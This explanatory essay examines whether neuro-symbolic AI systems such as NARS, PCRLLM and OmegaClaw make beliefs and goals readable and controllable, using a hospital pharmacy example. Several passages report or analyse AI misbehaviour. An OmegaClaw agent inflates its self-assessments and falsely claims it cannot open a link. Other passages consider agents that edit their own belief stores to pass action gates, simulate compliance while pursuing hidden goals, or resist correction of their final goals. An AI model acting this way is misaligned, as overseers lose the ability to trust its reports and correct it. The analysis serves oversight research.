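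For example, the model might output that amoxicillin is a penicillin and that penicillins are safe for Maria, both with a frequency of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.9. It might then deduce that amoxicillin is safe for her, with a confidence of 0.95. NAL's deduction formula gives a confidence of 0.81, so the checker would find that the model's value was too high.

The checker gives partial credit, up to 75 points per conclusion. Frequency and confidence are worth 25 points each, with full marks for a value within 0.05 of the correct one and none for a value off by 0.2 or more. The subject, the object, the link between them, the evidential base and the rule are worth 5 points each. The overconfident conclusion about amoxicillin would get about 5 of the 25 points for confidence, and about 55 points in total. A conclusion with both numbers right but the wrong drug would get 70. This scoring may be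 reasonable for measuring how well a model imitates NAL, but a hospital would have to reject any step about the wrong drug outright.

The checker also tests whether the conclusion of the first step appears among the premises of the second. The program can multiply the grade from this test by the grade for the individual steps to get an overall score without knowing the right answer. Several models can therefore attempt the same problem, and the program can choose the answer that follows NAL most closely.

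Li and colleagues tested this on problems they generated from random pairs of NAL inferences. The problems used made-up names such as ID_3939 so that a model could not answer from general knowledge. Each problem also included two irrelevant premises. Templates turned the statements into varied English, with phrases such as "usually true" in place of exact frequencies. The English left out confidence, and the reference answers gave every premise the default confidence of 0.9.

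The inferences followed nine patterns. Li and colleagues made three copies of a small language model, Qwen 2.5, and trained each on 100 examples from a different set of three patterns. They tested all three copies on the same 100 problems, which covered all nine patterns. They ran the experiment with models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. With the smallest models, picking the highest-scoring of the three answers worked better than relying on any single copy. Combining the first step from one copy with the second step from another helped further, though less with the largest models.

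Larger models did better, but the results were still poor. Even with a fairly lenient pass mark, in many settings the models gave valid answers to no more than a fifth of the problems. The larger models also made more formatting errors, such as leaving a bracket open, so Li and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek R1, repair the output. The models tested were all tiny by 2026 standards and had very little training on the task, so stronger models might do much better.

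But even a much stronger model could invent a premise, and the checker would not detect it, because it does not compare premises with the text of the problem. If Maria's notes mention only a rash, the model could write "Maria has taken penicillin without a reaction" and reason correctly from that premise. Li and colleagues acknowledge this. Users can see the premises, but they have to reject false ones by hand. The system could make this easier by requiring a quotation from the notes for each premise, although someone would still have to judge whether the quotation supports it.

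### Agents that call a logic engine

In OmegaClaw, the language model also decides whether to use formal logic. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel describes this type of agent as an ordinary language model with a "thin but real" layer of symbolic memory and reasoning on top.

The agent runs in a loop. At each turn, the program prompts the language model with a list of available skills, recent history and the results of the last skill it used. The model then chooses what to do next. According to *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, the skills include searching the web, running shell commands, reading and writing files, and formal reasoning with NAL or PLN. The agent has a working memory, a long-term memory and the AtomSpace, Hyperon's knowledge graph. By default, the agent can continue for up to 50 turns after a new message.

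Neither this guide nor ASI Alliance's *OmegaClaw Core*, the project's introductory page, specifies who assigns the initial truth values. The guide describes both logic engines as "orchestrated by the LLM", so the language model presumably writes the premises it sends to them and assigns their truth values.

The skills in the guide's examples do not return a frequency or a confidence. One analyzes share prices and returns "BUY" whenever an indicator is higher than at its previous reading. In the sample output for Amazon, a rise in a moving average from 177.02 to 177.47 is enough. Another searches the web and returns the title, address and first 200 characters of each result. Before NAL could use a "BUY" signal, the model would have to turn it into a statement and estimate how much evidence it represents. If the model assigned a confidence of 0.9, a tiny movement in one average would count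 as much as nine good cases.

The agent does not appear to have to follow the logic's conclusions either. The guide describes no step that blocks an action when NAL or PLN gives it too little support. A skill's result goes back into the prompt as text, and the language model decides what to do with it. ASI Alliance warns that the agent may modify its own "skills, memory, and operational logic" while it runs. A hospital that added its own rule about releasing drugs would need to keep that rule where the agent could not edit it.

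Brady's system connects logic to action more directly. In one example, the NARS engine twice observes that there is food, that it grabs the food, and that it then has food. It forms a rule from this. The next time the engine observes food and its goal is to have some, it triggers the grab itself, without a language model to approve or overrule it.

ASI Alliance promotes OmegaClaw's "auditable proof trails". A logic engine can provide such a trail for its own inferences, but not for decisions the language model makes without it. An undated draft, *Architectural Comparison*, gives some evidence of how often an agent uses its symbolic tools. The draft is narrated by an agent called MeTTaClaw, an earlier name for OmegaClaw. The agent reports that in April 2026, in 23% of cycles "when facing logical uncertainty", it used commands in MeTTa, Hyperon's programming language, without being asked. This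 is weak evidence because a single agent was observing itself, and the draft acknowledges that the wording of the agent's prompt may explain the figure.

The draft proposes a better experiment with four versions of the agent: the full system, one without symbolic tools, one without the continuous loop, and one with neither. Each would run for at least 500 cycles with the same language model. The draft predicts that the symbolic tools will lengthen chains of reasoning, while the loop and memory will help the agent keep pursuing a goal. It gives no results from this comparison, so the logic's contribution is still unknown.

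Goertzel plans to make OmegaClaw depend less on the language model's own judgment. Given an uncertain report of a software flaw, the agent would check whether it can reproduce the flaw, whether the faulty code is in the version the company uses, and whether an attacker could reach it. Each result would raise or lower its belief that the flaw is a real danger. Most of the evidence would come from tests, although the model would still have to choose them and translate their results.

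### Where errors enter

| Design | What the network supplies | What the logic or checker can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | A probability for each symbol | Readings that break a rule or conflict with a known result | A wrong rule or label; a wrong reading that fits the rules |
| Gabriel and Wang's pipeline | Formal statements | Programs that do not run; wrong answers, if the right answer is known | Well-formed statements with the wrong meaning |
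| PCRLLM | Premises and reasoning steps | Steps and truth values that do not follow from the premises | Invented or misread premises |
| OmegaClaw | The decision to use logic and, apparently, the premises and their numbers | Invalid inferences, because the engine computes the conclusions itself | Wrong premises or numbers; decisions that bypass the engine |

Suppose a leaflet warns against giving a drug to patients with kidney disease, and the network misses the word "not". All four designs can reason correctly from the resulting false statement. The logic can expose the error only if the system also has conflicting information. If a drug registry contains the same warning and the network reads it correctly, NAL would pool one statement for "this drug is safe with kidney disease" and one against. With equal evidence on both sides, the claim's frequency would be 0.5, below the hospital's threshold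 of 0.9.

This safeguard fails if the same language model misreads both documents in the same way. The leaflet and the registry have different input numbers, so NARS would treat the two false statements as independent evidence. If each has a frequency of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.9, pooling them raises the agent's confidence in the mistake to 0.95. Detecting this would require a provenance record that identifies both each document and the model that translated it.

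## Does an explicit belief store show people what the system believes?

A pharmacist who suspects the agent has misread a leaflet can open the belief store and look for the false statement. But the pharmacist sees only words and numbers, and has to assume that the agent uses the words as a person would.

### The case for readable beliefs

Suppose the agent refuses to release a drug to Maria. The pharmacist looks up the conclusion and finds two premises: the drug is unsafe for people with kidney disease, and Maria has kidney disease. The second premise came from a scanned note that actually says "no kidney disease", so the pharmacist deletes the premise and the agent recalculates.

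This trace is more reliable than many explanations of neural networks because it records the calculation that produced the answer. *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such traces with LIME and SHAP, popular tools that explain a network's decision by fitting a simpler model to its behavior in similar cases. The simpler model may point to a reason that the network did not use. Guo and colleagues also argue that current standards mostly check whether a company has procedures for managing risk, not whether a particular decision was correct. An auditor can use a symbolic trace to check the decision.

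Marra and colleagues consider a hybrid system interpretable by design if its reasoning is limited enough to follow and each symbol means the same thing in the neural network and the logic. The system must also use its symbols while it runs. Some hybrids use logical rules only in training, to penalize a network whose outputs break them, so they leave no symbolic trace of later decisions.

Even when a system meets these conditions, its trace does not explain the neural part, as Marra and colleagues concede. The pharmacist can see that the network output "kidney disease", but not why. That hardly matters here, because anyone can check the output against the note. If the network had inferred kidney disease from a scan, the pharmacist would need a specialist to check it.

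### Misleading names

Drew McDermott's 1976 paper, the source of the warning about the symbol HAPPINESS, was aimed at programmers misled by their own labels. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his main example, in which a researcher who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question" of whether it understands anything. McDermott suggested naming the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it implemented some part of understanding. According to a summary by Jocelyn Ireson-Paine, he also spent three pages applying the same criticism to "is a" links between concepts. *Truly Part of You* makes the statement that happiness is a state of mind look much less impressive by writing it as IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073).

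The pharmacy's belief store has the same problem. If someone replaced "amoxicillin" with G0034 and "safe for Maria" with G1073 throughout, NAL would compute the same frequencies and confidences, because its rules never use the English words. The words help only the reader, and they can mislead. Suppose source A counted only deaths as harm, while the hospital also counts severe rashes. "This drug is safe" would look the same under either definition.

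One reply is that a symbol's meaning comes from more than its name. Pei Wang holds that the meaning of a term in NARS depends on its relations to other terms in the system's experience. Under its new name, "safe for Maria" would still be linked to the same drugs and reports. A pharmacist could follow those links to source A and read how it defined harm, if the provenance record goes back that far.

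Misleading names are also common outside symbolic AI. Mitchell extends McDermott's complaint to the word "learning" in "machine learning", and to benchmarks named after abilities, such as reading comprehension, that they tested only narrowly. But someone reading a belief store depends on the names far more than someone testing a system's behavior does.

### How a symbol acquires the wrong meaning

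In many hybrid systems, a neural network decides when a symbol applies, and it learns this from the system's final answers. The network can learn unintended meanings for the symbols that still lead to right answers, which is called a reasoning shortcut. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a system that learns to add handwritten digits from only two examples. One shows a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and the other a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5.

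| Handwritten digit | Intended reading | Shortcut reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |

With the shortcut, the system computes 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, so it gets both sums right while misreading all four digits. Two more examples would rule this out. If one shows two 5s with the sum 10, the system has to read a 5 as 5, and then it has to read the 4 as 4 to get 9. If the other shows a 5 and a 3 with the sum 8, the system has to read the 3 as 3, and then the 2 as 2 to get 5.

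More examples don't always help. Consider a self-driving car with the rule that it must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Marconato and colleagues give a formula for the number of shortcuts in such a task, which in simplified form is

`N = Σ_α [β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data] − 1`

Here g is the true situation, such as "pedestrian, no red light". A map α takes each true situation to the one the network outputs, and β is the rule that turns a situation into an action. The bracket equals 1 if a map always leads to the right action and 0 otherwise. Subtracting 1 leaves out the intended map, in which the network outputs every situation correctly.

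The car can face four situations: no pedestrian or red light, only a pedestrian, only a red light, or both. It may drive on only in the first, so the network has to report that one correctly. If the network confuses the other three with each other, the car will still stop. That allows 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps from actual to reported situations, of which 26 are shortcuts. This count is for training data that include all four situations, so more images would not lower it. Using one network that sees only the traffic light and another that sees only the road would remove all the shortcuts in this example.

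Suppose the car's network labels pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians. The car stops whenever it should, but when it stops for a pedestrian, its trace gives a red light as the reason. The error becomes dangerous if engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency when no pedestrians are in the way. The ambulance would mistake a pedestrian for a red light and drive on.

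### How common shortcuts are

Emanuele Marconato, Stefano Teso and colleagues measured this in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023). They compared DeepProbLog with Semantic Loss, which penalizes a network during training for breaking the rules, and Logic Tensor Networks, which use fuzzy logic. For each method, they trained models on every possible combination of inputs and collected 30 that solved the task almost perfectly. When the task was to say whether three bits contained an odd number of 1s, all of the models had learned a shortcut. When it was to add two digits, between 83% and 100% had, depending on the method. Making the models process each input separately reduced the share to zero in both tasks.

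Separate processing was not enough when the training data left out some combinations. In a harder version of the addition task, the training data included only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with only even digits and eight with only odd ones. The sums and the digits each received an F1 score, which penalizes both false reports and missed cases and is 100 for a perfect result.

| Method | Score for sums | Score for digits | Score for digits with three remedies |
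|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 | 96.2 |
| Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 | 47.2 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 | 98.5 |

The models got most sums right while misreading almost every digit. The three remedies were to label some of the digits, to encourage the network to use all its symbols, and to require that its output contain enough information to redraw the image. No single remedy solved the problem for any method. Training on two tasks at once worked better in another experiment, where models that learned to add and multiply the same digits scored above 98 on the digits, compared with about 0 for models that learned only to add.

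The researchers also tested DeepProbLog on real driving scenes, with 21 symbols for things such as obstacles and traffic lights, and four possible actions. It scored 71.4 on actions but 39.4 on symbols. Training it on symbol labels raised the symbol score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. The 21-point gain suggests that, without those labels, the system chose some of the correct actions using symbols with the wrong meaning. But the symbol score stayed low even with labels, so some of the errors must have other causes, such as difficult scenes or the poor labels that the researchers found for left turns.

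Marconato and colleagues point out that a shortcut does no harm if people want only correct answers on familiar cases. But it undermines the argument for transparency, because a person who reads the symbols gets a false account of why the system acted.

### Remedies for shortcuts

The most direct remedy is to label the symbols, but labeling takes a lot of work, and a flexible network may need labels for every combination of symbols. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) gets by with fewer labels by giving the network a few labeled examples, called prototypes, and classifying new inputs by their similarity to them. With one labeled example per symbol, DeepProbLog's symbol score rose from 4% to 96% on the task with even and odd digits, and from 25% to 94% on a logic task. This works only if inputs with the same meaning look similar to the network. Handwritten digits usually do, but street scenes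 with a pedestrian may not, because the pedestrian can be a small part of a crowded image.

Before training anything, developers can also check whether any other way of assigning meanings to the symbols would satisfy all the rules. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats this check as a logic problem. In an example with the digits 0 to 3, a network can swap 1 and 2 without anyone noticing. The paper traces such failures to symmetries in the rules. The driving rule has such a symmetry, since "pedestrian or red light" means the same as "red light or pedestrian".

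If shortcuts remain, the system can at least report its uncertainty. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) trains several networks on the same task and encourages them to give the symbols different meanings. One network might confuse pedestrians with red lights while another reads both correctly. Averaging their outputs gives uncertain probabilities for "pedestrian" and "red light", but a confident one for "green light", on which the networks agree. A user could then see which symbols to distrust, though not which of the competing meanings is right.

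These remedies have worked best on simple images. Marconato and colleagues list ten types of remedy in the August 2026 version of their overview. By then, researchers had tested four of them, including labels and prototypes, on the driving task, and none had removed every shortcut.

People can sometimes correct a misleading symbol by finding out afterwards what it means and renaming it. This works if a network has simply swapped "pedestrian" and "red light", but if it uses "red light" for both, renaming can't separate them.

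Language models have a similar problem. According to Marconato and colleagues, a 2025 study by Stein and others found that models asked to name concepts and write a program for a task sometimes invented symbols that did not match the input but still got high accuracy. This matters for agents such as OmegaClaw, whose premises apparently come from a language model. Pretraining on huge amounts of text and images probably gives such models a better grasp of ordinary concepts than a small network can learn from sums alone. However, Marconato and colleagues cite evidence that vision-language models can miss basic visual concepts.

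### Concepts that people don't have

In the examples so far, each symbol had a correct human meaning that the network failed to learn. A capable system might also use concepts that people have no words for. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, examined this problem in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief could steal the diamond and put a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera. The AI's internal model may contain the information that the diamond is gone, while its owners still see a diamond on camera.

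To make the problem precise, the report supposes that the AI and its owners each reason with a Bayesian network. The owners' network has a variable for whether the diamond is in the vault, and that variable affects what the camera shows. The AI's network predicts the video much better, but it may have no such variable. It might instead track the positions of vast numbers of atoms. In that case, the owners couldn't look up whether the diamond was there, even if every variable in the AI's network had an explicit probability.

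The owners could train a separate program, which the report calls a reporter, to translate the AI's variables into answers to human questions, using cases in which they already know the answer. A reporter that translates correctly would do well on these cases, but so would one that works out what a person watching the video would believe. The two disagree only when the video fools people, and in those cases the owners don't have the right answer to train on. As with a reasoning shortcut, the training data fit both the intended meaning and an unintended one.

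In the pharmacy, the agent might discover that a drug is safe for a group of patients defined by a complicated pattern in forty blood values. It could store this as "the drug is safe for group 4471", with a frequency, a confidence and complete provenance. The pharmacist could read the statement but would not know what group 4471 was. If the agent used the closest familiar description, such as "patients with mild kidney disease", the statement would be easy to understand but wrong for some patients.

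Supporters of symbolic AI can reply that people should choose the vocabulary. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) describes an earlier proposal to do this in three stages. People write an initial list of concepts for the task, developers link these concepts to the network's internal representations, and users then extend and correct the list through feedback. This would prevent group 4471 from entering the store without an explanation. But reasoning shortcuts arise in the second stage. A fixed list may also cause the system to lose patterns that make its predictions good, or leave those patterns in the network, where nobody can read them.

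A shared vocabulary does not guarantee that people will make good corrections either. Scaraggi and colleagues cite an analysis of 370 experiments in which people and AI systems worked together. On average, the teams did worse than the better of the two working alone, especially on decision tasks. Those experiments covered many kinds of AI, so they don't show how well people would do with a readable belief store, but they suggest that it should be tested.

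### Millions of readable statements

A belief store can also be too large for a person to read in practice, which is easy to miss when the examples in this field are small. Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to write down common-sense knowledge as logical statements, and over the following decades its staff built up a store of tens of millions. Reading ten million of them at ten seconds each would take one person about 14 years, working 2,000 hours a year.

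Reading the statements one by one would not be enough, because beliefs have consequences in combination. "Drug X raises the level of drug Y in the blood" and "Maria takes drug Y" are unremarkable separately, but together they may mean that drug X is dangerous for her. Ten million statements form about 50 trillion pairs. The record of how the system reached a single conclusion can also become too long to read. If every step combines two premises, a conclusion ten steps deep can depend on up to 1,024 starting statements, and one twenty steps deep on more than a million. NARS limits the length of this record, which makes it incomplete.

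People can still use the store without reading all of it. A pharmacist can ask for everything about Maria or for the main reasons for one conclusion, and a program can search for contradictions overnight. Developers can't run such exact searches on a neural network's weights.

Staff can search the store only for beliefs they think to look for. A false belief about a rare drug could stay there until the first patient needs that drug, and a missing belief is even harder to notice. The hospital could have a language model summarize the store, but the staff would have to trust the model's selection. This is why Marra and colleagues' condition that reasoning be limited matters so much. The condition is realistic for a single decision about a drug, but much less so for everything that a general-purpose agent believes.

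### An agent's beliefs about itself

Some of the beliefs that matter most for safety are about the agent's own abilities and behavior. Goertzel describes an example from Max Botnick, the first agent his group built on OmegaClaw. Patrick Hammer, OmegaClaw's main developer, asked the agent to audit its beliefs about itself. It recorded seven and found none of them inflated. When a colleague, Kevin, challenged them, some turned out to be inflated.

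Goertzel's post gives two different counts of the inflated beliefs that Kevin caught. In one quoted message, the agent reported that five of the seven beliefs were inflated and that only Kevin's challenge exposed them, and Goertzel repeats the figure of five in his own words. In a later message, the agent reported that its own audit had caught none and that Kevin had caught two of the seven. Perhaps five were inflated and Kevin identified only two, but then the post doesn't explain how the other three were found. It also doesn't list the seven beliefs or explain how anyone decided that they were inflated. This anecdote comes from the system's developer, and much of it rests on the agent's own messages.

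Goertzel attributes the failure to compartmentalization. The agent checked each belief against information from the same context, but the evidence against it was in other contexts. With help from language models, he wrote a mathematical paper on honesty in AI agents. After the agent objected that an audit cannot penalize errors it does not detect, he added a limit on how much dishonesty can remain, which depends on θ, the share of hidden inconsistencies that audits expose. If θ is zero, no penalty for dishonesty is large enough to help. He therefore proposes audits that compare beliefs across contexts on a fixed schedule, whether or not the agent has noticed a problem. The agent estimated θ at 0.286, or two out of seven. If five beliefs were inflated, Kevin's share would be two out of five, or 0.4.

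All seven beliefs were explicit, so anyone with access could have read them. But an inflated belief looks just like an accurate one, so a reader would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as a log of what the agent had done. In a simpler example from the same conversation, the agent told Goertzel that it could not open a Google Drive link, but after he questioned this, it opened the link and read the file.

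A few days later, Goertzel asked whether the agent could change its own code to audit for contradictions. It replied that it had already built and tested most of the parts, but that they were not yet running in its main loop. An operator would have to inspect the code to confirm this, since the reply was another of the agent's statements about itself.

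## Can explicit beliefs and goals keep an agent's actions under control?

The simplest way to control an agent through its beliefs is an action gate, a separate program that allows an action only if the belief behind it meets set thresholds. Suppose the hospital tightens its earlier rule so that the agent may release a drug only if "this drug is safe for this type of patient" has an expectation of at least 0.9 and a confidence of at least 0.95. Otherwise, the agent must ask a pharmacist.

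| Evidence | Expectation | Confidence | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 good cases out of 4 | 0.900 | 0.800 | Ask |
| Source A: 19 out of 20 | 0.929 | 0.952 | Release |
| Sources A and B pooled: 20 out of 25 | 0.788 | 0.962 | Ask |
| 901 out of 1,000 | 0.901 | 0.999 | Release |

Four good cases are enough to meet the expectation threshold, but meeting the confidence threshold takes at least 19 when k is 1. Source A only just has enough cases for both. Adding source B raises the confidence, so a gate that checked only confidence would still release the drug. But the expectation falls to 0.788, so the agent has to ask.

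The last row is less reassuring, because the gate releases a drug that harmed 99 of 1,000 patients. A hospital might accept that rate for mild rashes but not for deaths. Neither number measures how serious a harm is, so the hospital would need different cut-offs for different harms.

The gate's effect also depends on which statement it checks. The agent has a confidence of only 0.81 that the drug is safe for Maria, which it deduces from source A and a confidence of 0.9 that she is the right type of patient. More cases would not raise this to the cut-off, because a conclusion's confidence can't exceed that of its weakest premise, and the 0.9 for Maria's patient type is already too low. The agent will therefore always have to ask if the gate checks the statement about Maria, but if the gate checks only the general statement, the agent could release the drug to someone it has wrongly classified.

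Asking a pharmacist helps only if the pharmacist judges the case well, since one who approves every request adds delay without protection. Scaraggi and colleagues report that people working with AI tend to rely on its output too much or too little, and that when the AI outperforms the person, the two together are more likely to do worse than the AI alone.

### What gets past the gate

A false belief passes a gate as easily as a true one with the same numbers. If three users say that a drug is safe and the agent stores each statement with the default confidence of 0.9, the pooled belief has a confidence of 0.964 and an expectation of 0.982. The gate would then release the drug without any reported cases.

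The gate also can't catch harms that nobody has represented. If source A counted only deaths, the belief that the drug is safe can pass both cut-offs even if the drug causes kidney damage. Engineers can avoid one version of this problem by requiring evidence of safety instead of checking for evidence of harm, so that the gate blocks a drug the system has no evidence about.

An agent that can write to its own belief store can open the gate itself by adding favorable statements or deleting source B's report. Keeping the cut-offs in a program the agent cannot edit does not prevent this. The gate could ignore evidence the agent supplied, but only if someone other than the agent keeps the provenance records. The agent's account of itself cannot replace those records, since Max Botnick's own audit missed its inflated beliefs.

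### What an agent believes and what it wants

Two pharmacy agents could hold identical beliefs, including that a drug harms one patient in twenty and that releasing it now would shorten the queue. One wants to protect patients and asks for advice, while the other wants a short queue and releases the drug. Someone who had read all their beliefs could not predict this difference. A gate would block some of the second agent's actions, but the agent would still use every permitted action to shorten the queue.

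To see what an agent wants, people need a record of its goals as well as its beliefs. NARS keeps both in the same format. In Pei Wang's undated online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, a goal is a statement that the system tries to make true, and each event has a desire-value alongside its truth-value. The desire-value of "Maria receives the drug" is the truth-value of the statement that this event is desired. The agent can therefore be nearly certain that Maria has not received the drug and still strongly desire that she receive it.

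NARS does not act on every goal it derives, because an action that serves one goal might ruin a more important one. When it derives a new goal, it first adjusts the desire-value of the event concerned, using the same revision rule that pools evidence for beliefs. Wang's course notes, *Problem Solving and Decision Making*, describe a yes-or-no rule that then turns the event into an active goal only if it is highly desired and looks achievable. NARS thus has its own action gate, but the gate checks for safety only if the agent's goals include safety.

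Many hybrid agents have no explicit record of their goals. In *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, Mikeda and Goertzel (2026) point out that most conversational agents rely on a language model whose motivation, if it has any, is implicit in prompts or training. Such an agent could have a readable belief store while whatever determines its choices remains in the weights.

### A readable goal with the wrong effect

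Even an explicit goal can lead to behavior that its author did not intend. Xu found an example in the way earlier NARS systems represented avoidance. An agent has learned that pressing a button while a light is on leads to being hurt 70% of the time, but that in general 90% of presses are not followed by hurt. Its operator wants it to avoid being hurt and enters the goal "not hurt", which is the usual convention.

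NARS looks for actions that lead to its goals. Since "not hurt" usually follows a press, the agent acquires a goal to press the button, although pressing doesn't prevent it from being hurt. When the light comes on, the reason to press (0.9) is still stronger than the reason not to (0.7), so the agent may press the button even though doing so is likely to hurt it. A pharmacy agent with the goal "no patient comes to harm" could make the same mistake. Since 95% of its releases are followed by no harm, it could conclude that it should release more drugs.

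Xu's solution is to give NARS a separate kind of statement, the anti-goal, for events to avoid. If hurt is an anti-goal and pressing under the light causes hurt, then pressing under the light also becomes an anti-goal, and the agent refrains. The agent gets a positive reason to act only when it has evidence that acting prevents the harm, which requires comparing what happens with and without the action. For example, if a machine overheats with the fan off and stays cool with it on, the agent can conclude that the fan prevents overheating. It could not conclude this if it had only seen cool readings with the fan on.

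Xu tested the new rules in four small simulations with a light, a button, food and hurt. In each, the agent pressed the button at random for 80 cycles and then followed its own conclusions for another 80. It learned to press when pressing brought food or prevented hurt, and not to press when pressing caused hurt or prevented food. The rules worked as intended in these simplest cases, but the simulations did not test an agent with many conflicting goals.

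Under Xu's rules, an agent does nothing unless some action has enough support. In standard reinforcement learning, which trains an agent with rewards, the agent picks the available action with the highest expected return, even if every option is bad. Designers can add "do nothing" to the options, but the agent will pick it only if it has the highest expected return. In a pharmacy, doing nothing is a sensible default when the alternative is releasing a doubtful drug, but waiting can also harm a patient who urgently needs treatment. Xu leaves a systematic comparison of the two approaches to future work.

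### Scoring actions against several goals

Mikeda and Goertzel's architecture is designed for agents built on a modular system such as OmegaClaw, with Hyperon's PLN helping to suggest actions. It represents needs such as competence, reducing uncertainty, care for the user, and legitimacy, which covers ethical and safety limits. The agent tries to keep each need within an acceptable range instead of maximizing it, so that, for example, it does not keep comforting someone who no longer needs comfort. The agent chooses among named actions, such as "clarify", "search the literature" or "stay silent", before producing any text. A log can then record which action it chose and the state of its needs at the time.

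The agent scores each possible action *a* by

`Score(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ · (∏ⱼ Cᵢⱼ)^(1/pᵢ) · ∏ₖ (1 − Dᵢₖ)`

where wᵢ is the weight of goal i, the C terms are considerations in favor of the action, pᵢ is the number of those considerations, and the D terms are objections. The middle part is a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven scores. Suppose that releasing a drug scores 0.9 on one safety consideration, such as its record in other patients, and 0.1 on another, such as how well it suits Maria's kidneys. The ordinary average is 0.5, but the geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.3. An objection of strength 0.95 then multiplies this by 0.05, leaving 0.015. Mikeda and Goertzel describe this effect as "veto-like".

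However, the formula applies the objection within one goal and then adds up the goals. In the next example, patient safety and quick service have equal weight, and the objection counts only under safety.

| Action | Patient safety (weight 0.5) | Quick service (weight 0.5) | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the drug | 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Ask the pharmacist | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

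The agent releases the drug despite an almost maximal safety objection, because quick service makes up for it. If the same objection also counted under quick service, the score for releasing the drug would fall to 0.03. Engineers who want the objection to act as a veto would have to enter it under every goal or put a separate gate after the scoring.

The formula does not use confidence either, so a safety score based on one patient counts as much as one based on a thousand. Mikeda and Goertzel record confidence as an annotation instead, so that the agent does not neglect goals that are hard to measure.

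The agent also combines this careful scoring with a faster method that responds to the most pressing need. The fast method gets more weight when the situation is urgent, and the careful scoring gets more when the situation is ambiguous or poses a safety risk. An objection could therefore have less influence in an emergency, unless the agent recognizes the risk.

Nobody has yet shown how well the design works. Mikeda and Goertzel present it as an architectural proposal with partial mathematics, not a complete implementation, and illustrate it with imagined conversations instead of experiments. They acknowledge that an agent could learn to simulate compliance while pursuing a hidden objective, but respond that its states, actions and confidence annotations should stay open to audit. An audit could find a mismatch between the agent's stated goals and its actions. But if a language model estimates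 the scores, it could give a high score to a dangerous action, and the log would show a correct calculation from a false input.

### Do goals stay the same?

Designers could supervise explicit goals more easily if the goals stayed as written. In the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (April 2012), Pei Wang debated whether they can with Luke Muehlhauser, who then led the Singularity Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. Wang argued that an intelligent system's goals necessarily change with its experience.

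In Wang's argument, a system such as NARS pursues a complex goal by deriving smaller goals from it, based on its beliefs about what leads to what. Those beliefs summarize limited experience, so a derived goal may fail to serve the original or even work against it. *A General Theory of Intelligence* adds that NARS then processes the derived goal independently, because remembering how every goal arose would take too many resources. Wang calls the result goal alienation, in which what began as a means becomes an end in itself.

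Suppose the hospital gives its agent the goal of getting drugs to patients quickly. The agent notices that calls to the pharmacist cause delays, and derives the goal of avoiding calls. The hospital later hires more pharmacists, and calls now take only seconds, but the agent still avoids them. An operator could find "avoid calls" in the goal store, but might not find the reason for it.

A designer could allow the agent to adopt only goals it can prove consistent with its original ones. Wang thinks this would produce a conventional computer program, which does only what its users literally ask. He also sees a good side to alienation, in which derived goals become independent of the original ones, since people came to enjoy art and music for their own sake in a similar way.

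Wang therefore thinks safety depends mainly on education. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, the developers of a NARS system would load some initial goals and beliefs, control its early experience, and release it when it is mature enough. They could then copy its memory into other systems, which would not need the same schooling. But nobody can fully control the experience of a complex system, so Wang offers no guarantee of safety. In the exchange, he adds that fixed, benign goals would not guarantee safety either, because a system can cause damage out of ignorance in a new situation.

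Muehlhauser agreed that an agent's instrumental goals, which it pursues as means, would change with experience. But he expected capable agents to preserve their final goals, which they pursue for their own sake. He relied on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, which gives it a reason to prevent changes to them. If the pharmacy agent's final goal is quick service, it can predict that replacing this goal with caution would slow service, so the change is bad by its present standards.

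This argument applies only to an agent whose final goals have a lasting special status, and which can foresee and influence changes to them. NARS, as Wang describes it, does not meet the first condition, because original and derived goals compete and an original goal can lose. A NARS agent could still derive "keep this goal" as a means of achieving the goal itself, but that derived goal would compete with the rest and might not prevail.

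Wang's argument depends on the agent being unable to keep track of what its goals are for. Every real system has limited resources, so some goals may always drift. But a more capable agent could check its derived goals against the original ones more often, and Wang does not show that the drift must be large. His case against guarantees is stronger than his case for relying on education. One reader of the exchange replied that people are bad at educating children, and that if educating an AI is even less predictable, that is a reason not to build one.

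If Wang is right, an agent can start with good goals and lose them, so operators have to keep reading its goals after they release it. Muehlhauser's position implies that an agent that starts with a bad final goal will tend to keep it. Even if that goal is explicit and might take only one line to correct, the agent would have a reason to stop anyone from correcting it.

Later in 2012, in *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, Wang considered the claim that almost any AI will derive goals such as protecting itself and acquiring resources. He agreed that such goals are very likely to form, but thought designers should keep them from becoming dominant rather than try to prevent them. People, after all, also have goals that would be dangerous if pursued at all costs. Explicit desire-values would make it partly practical to limit such goals in an AI, since an operator could set an alarm for when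 the desire for more computing power exceeds a certain level. The alarm would work only if the system represented that desire in a form the operator recognized.

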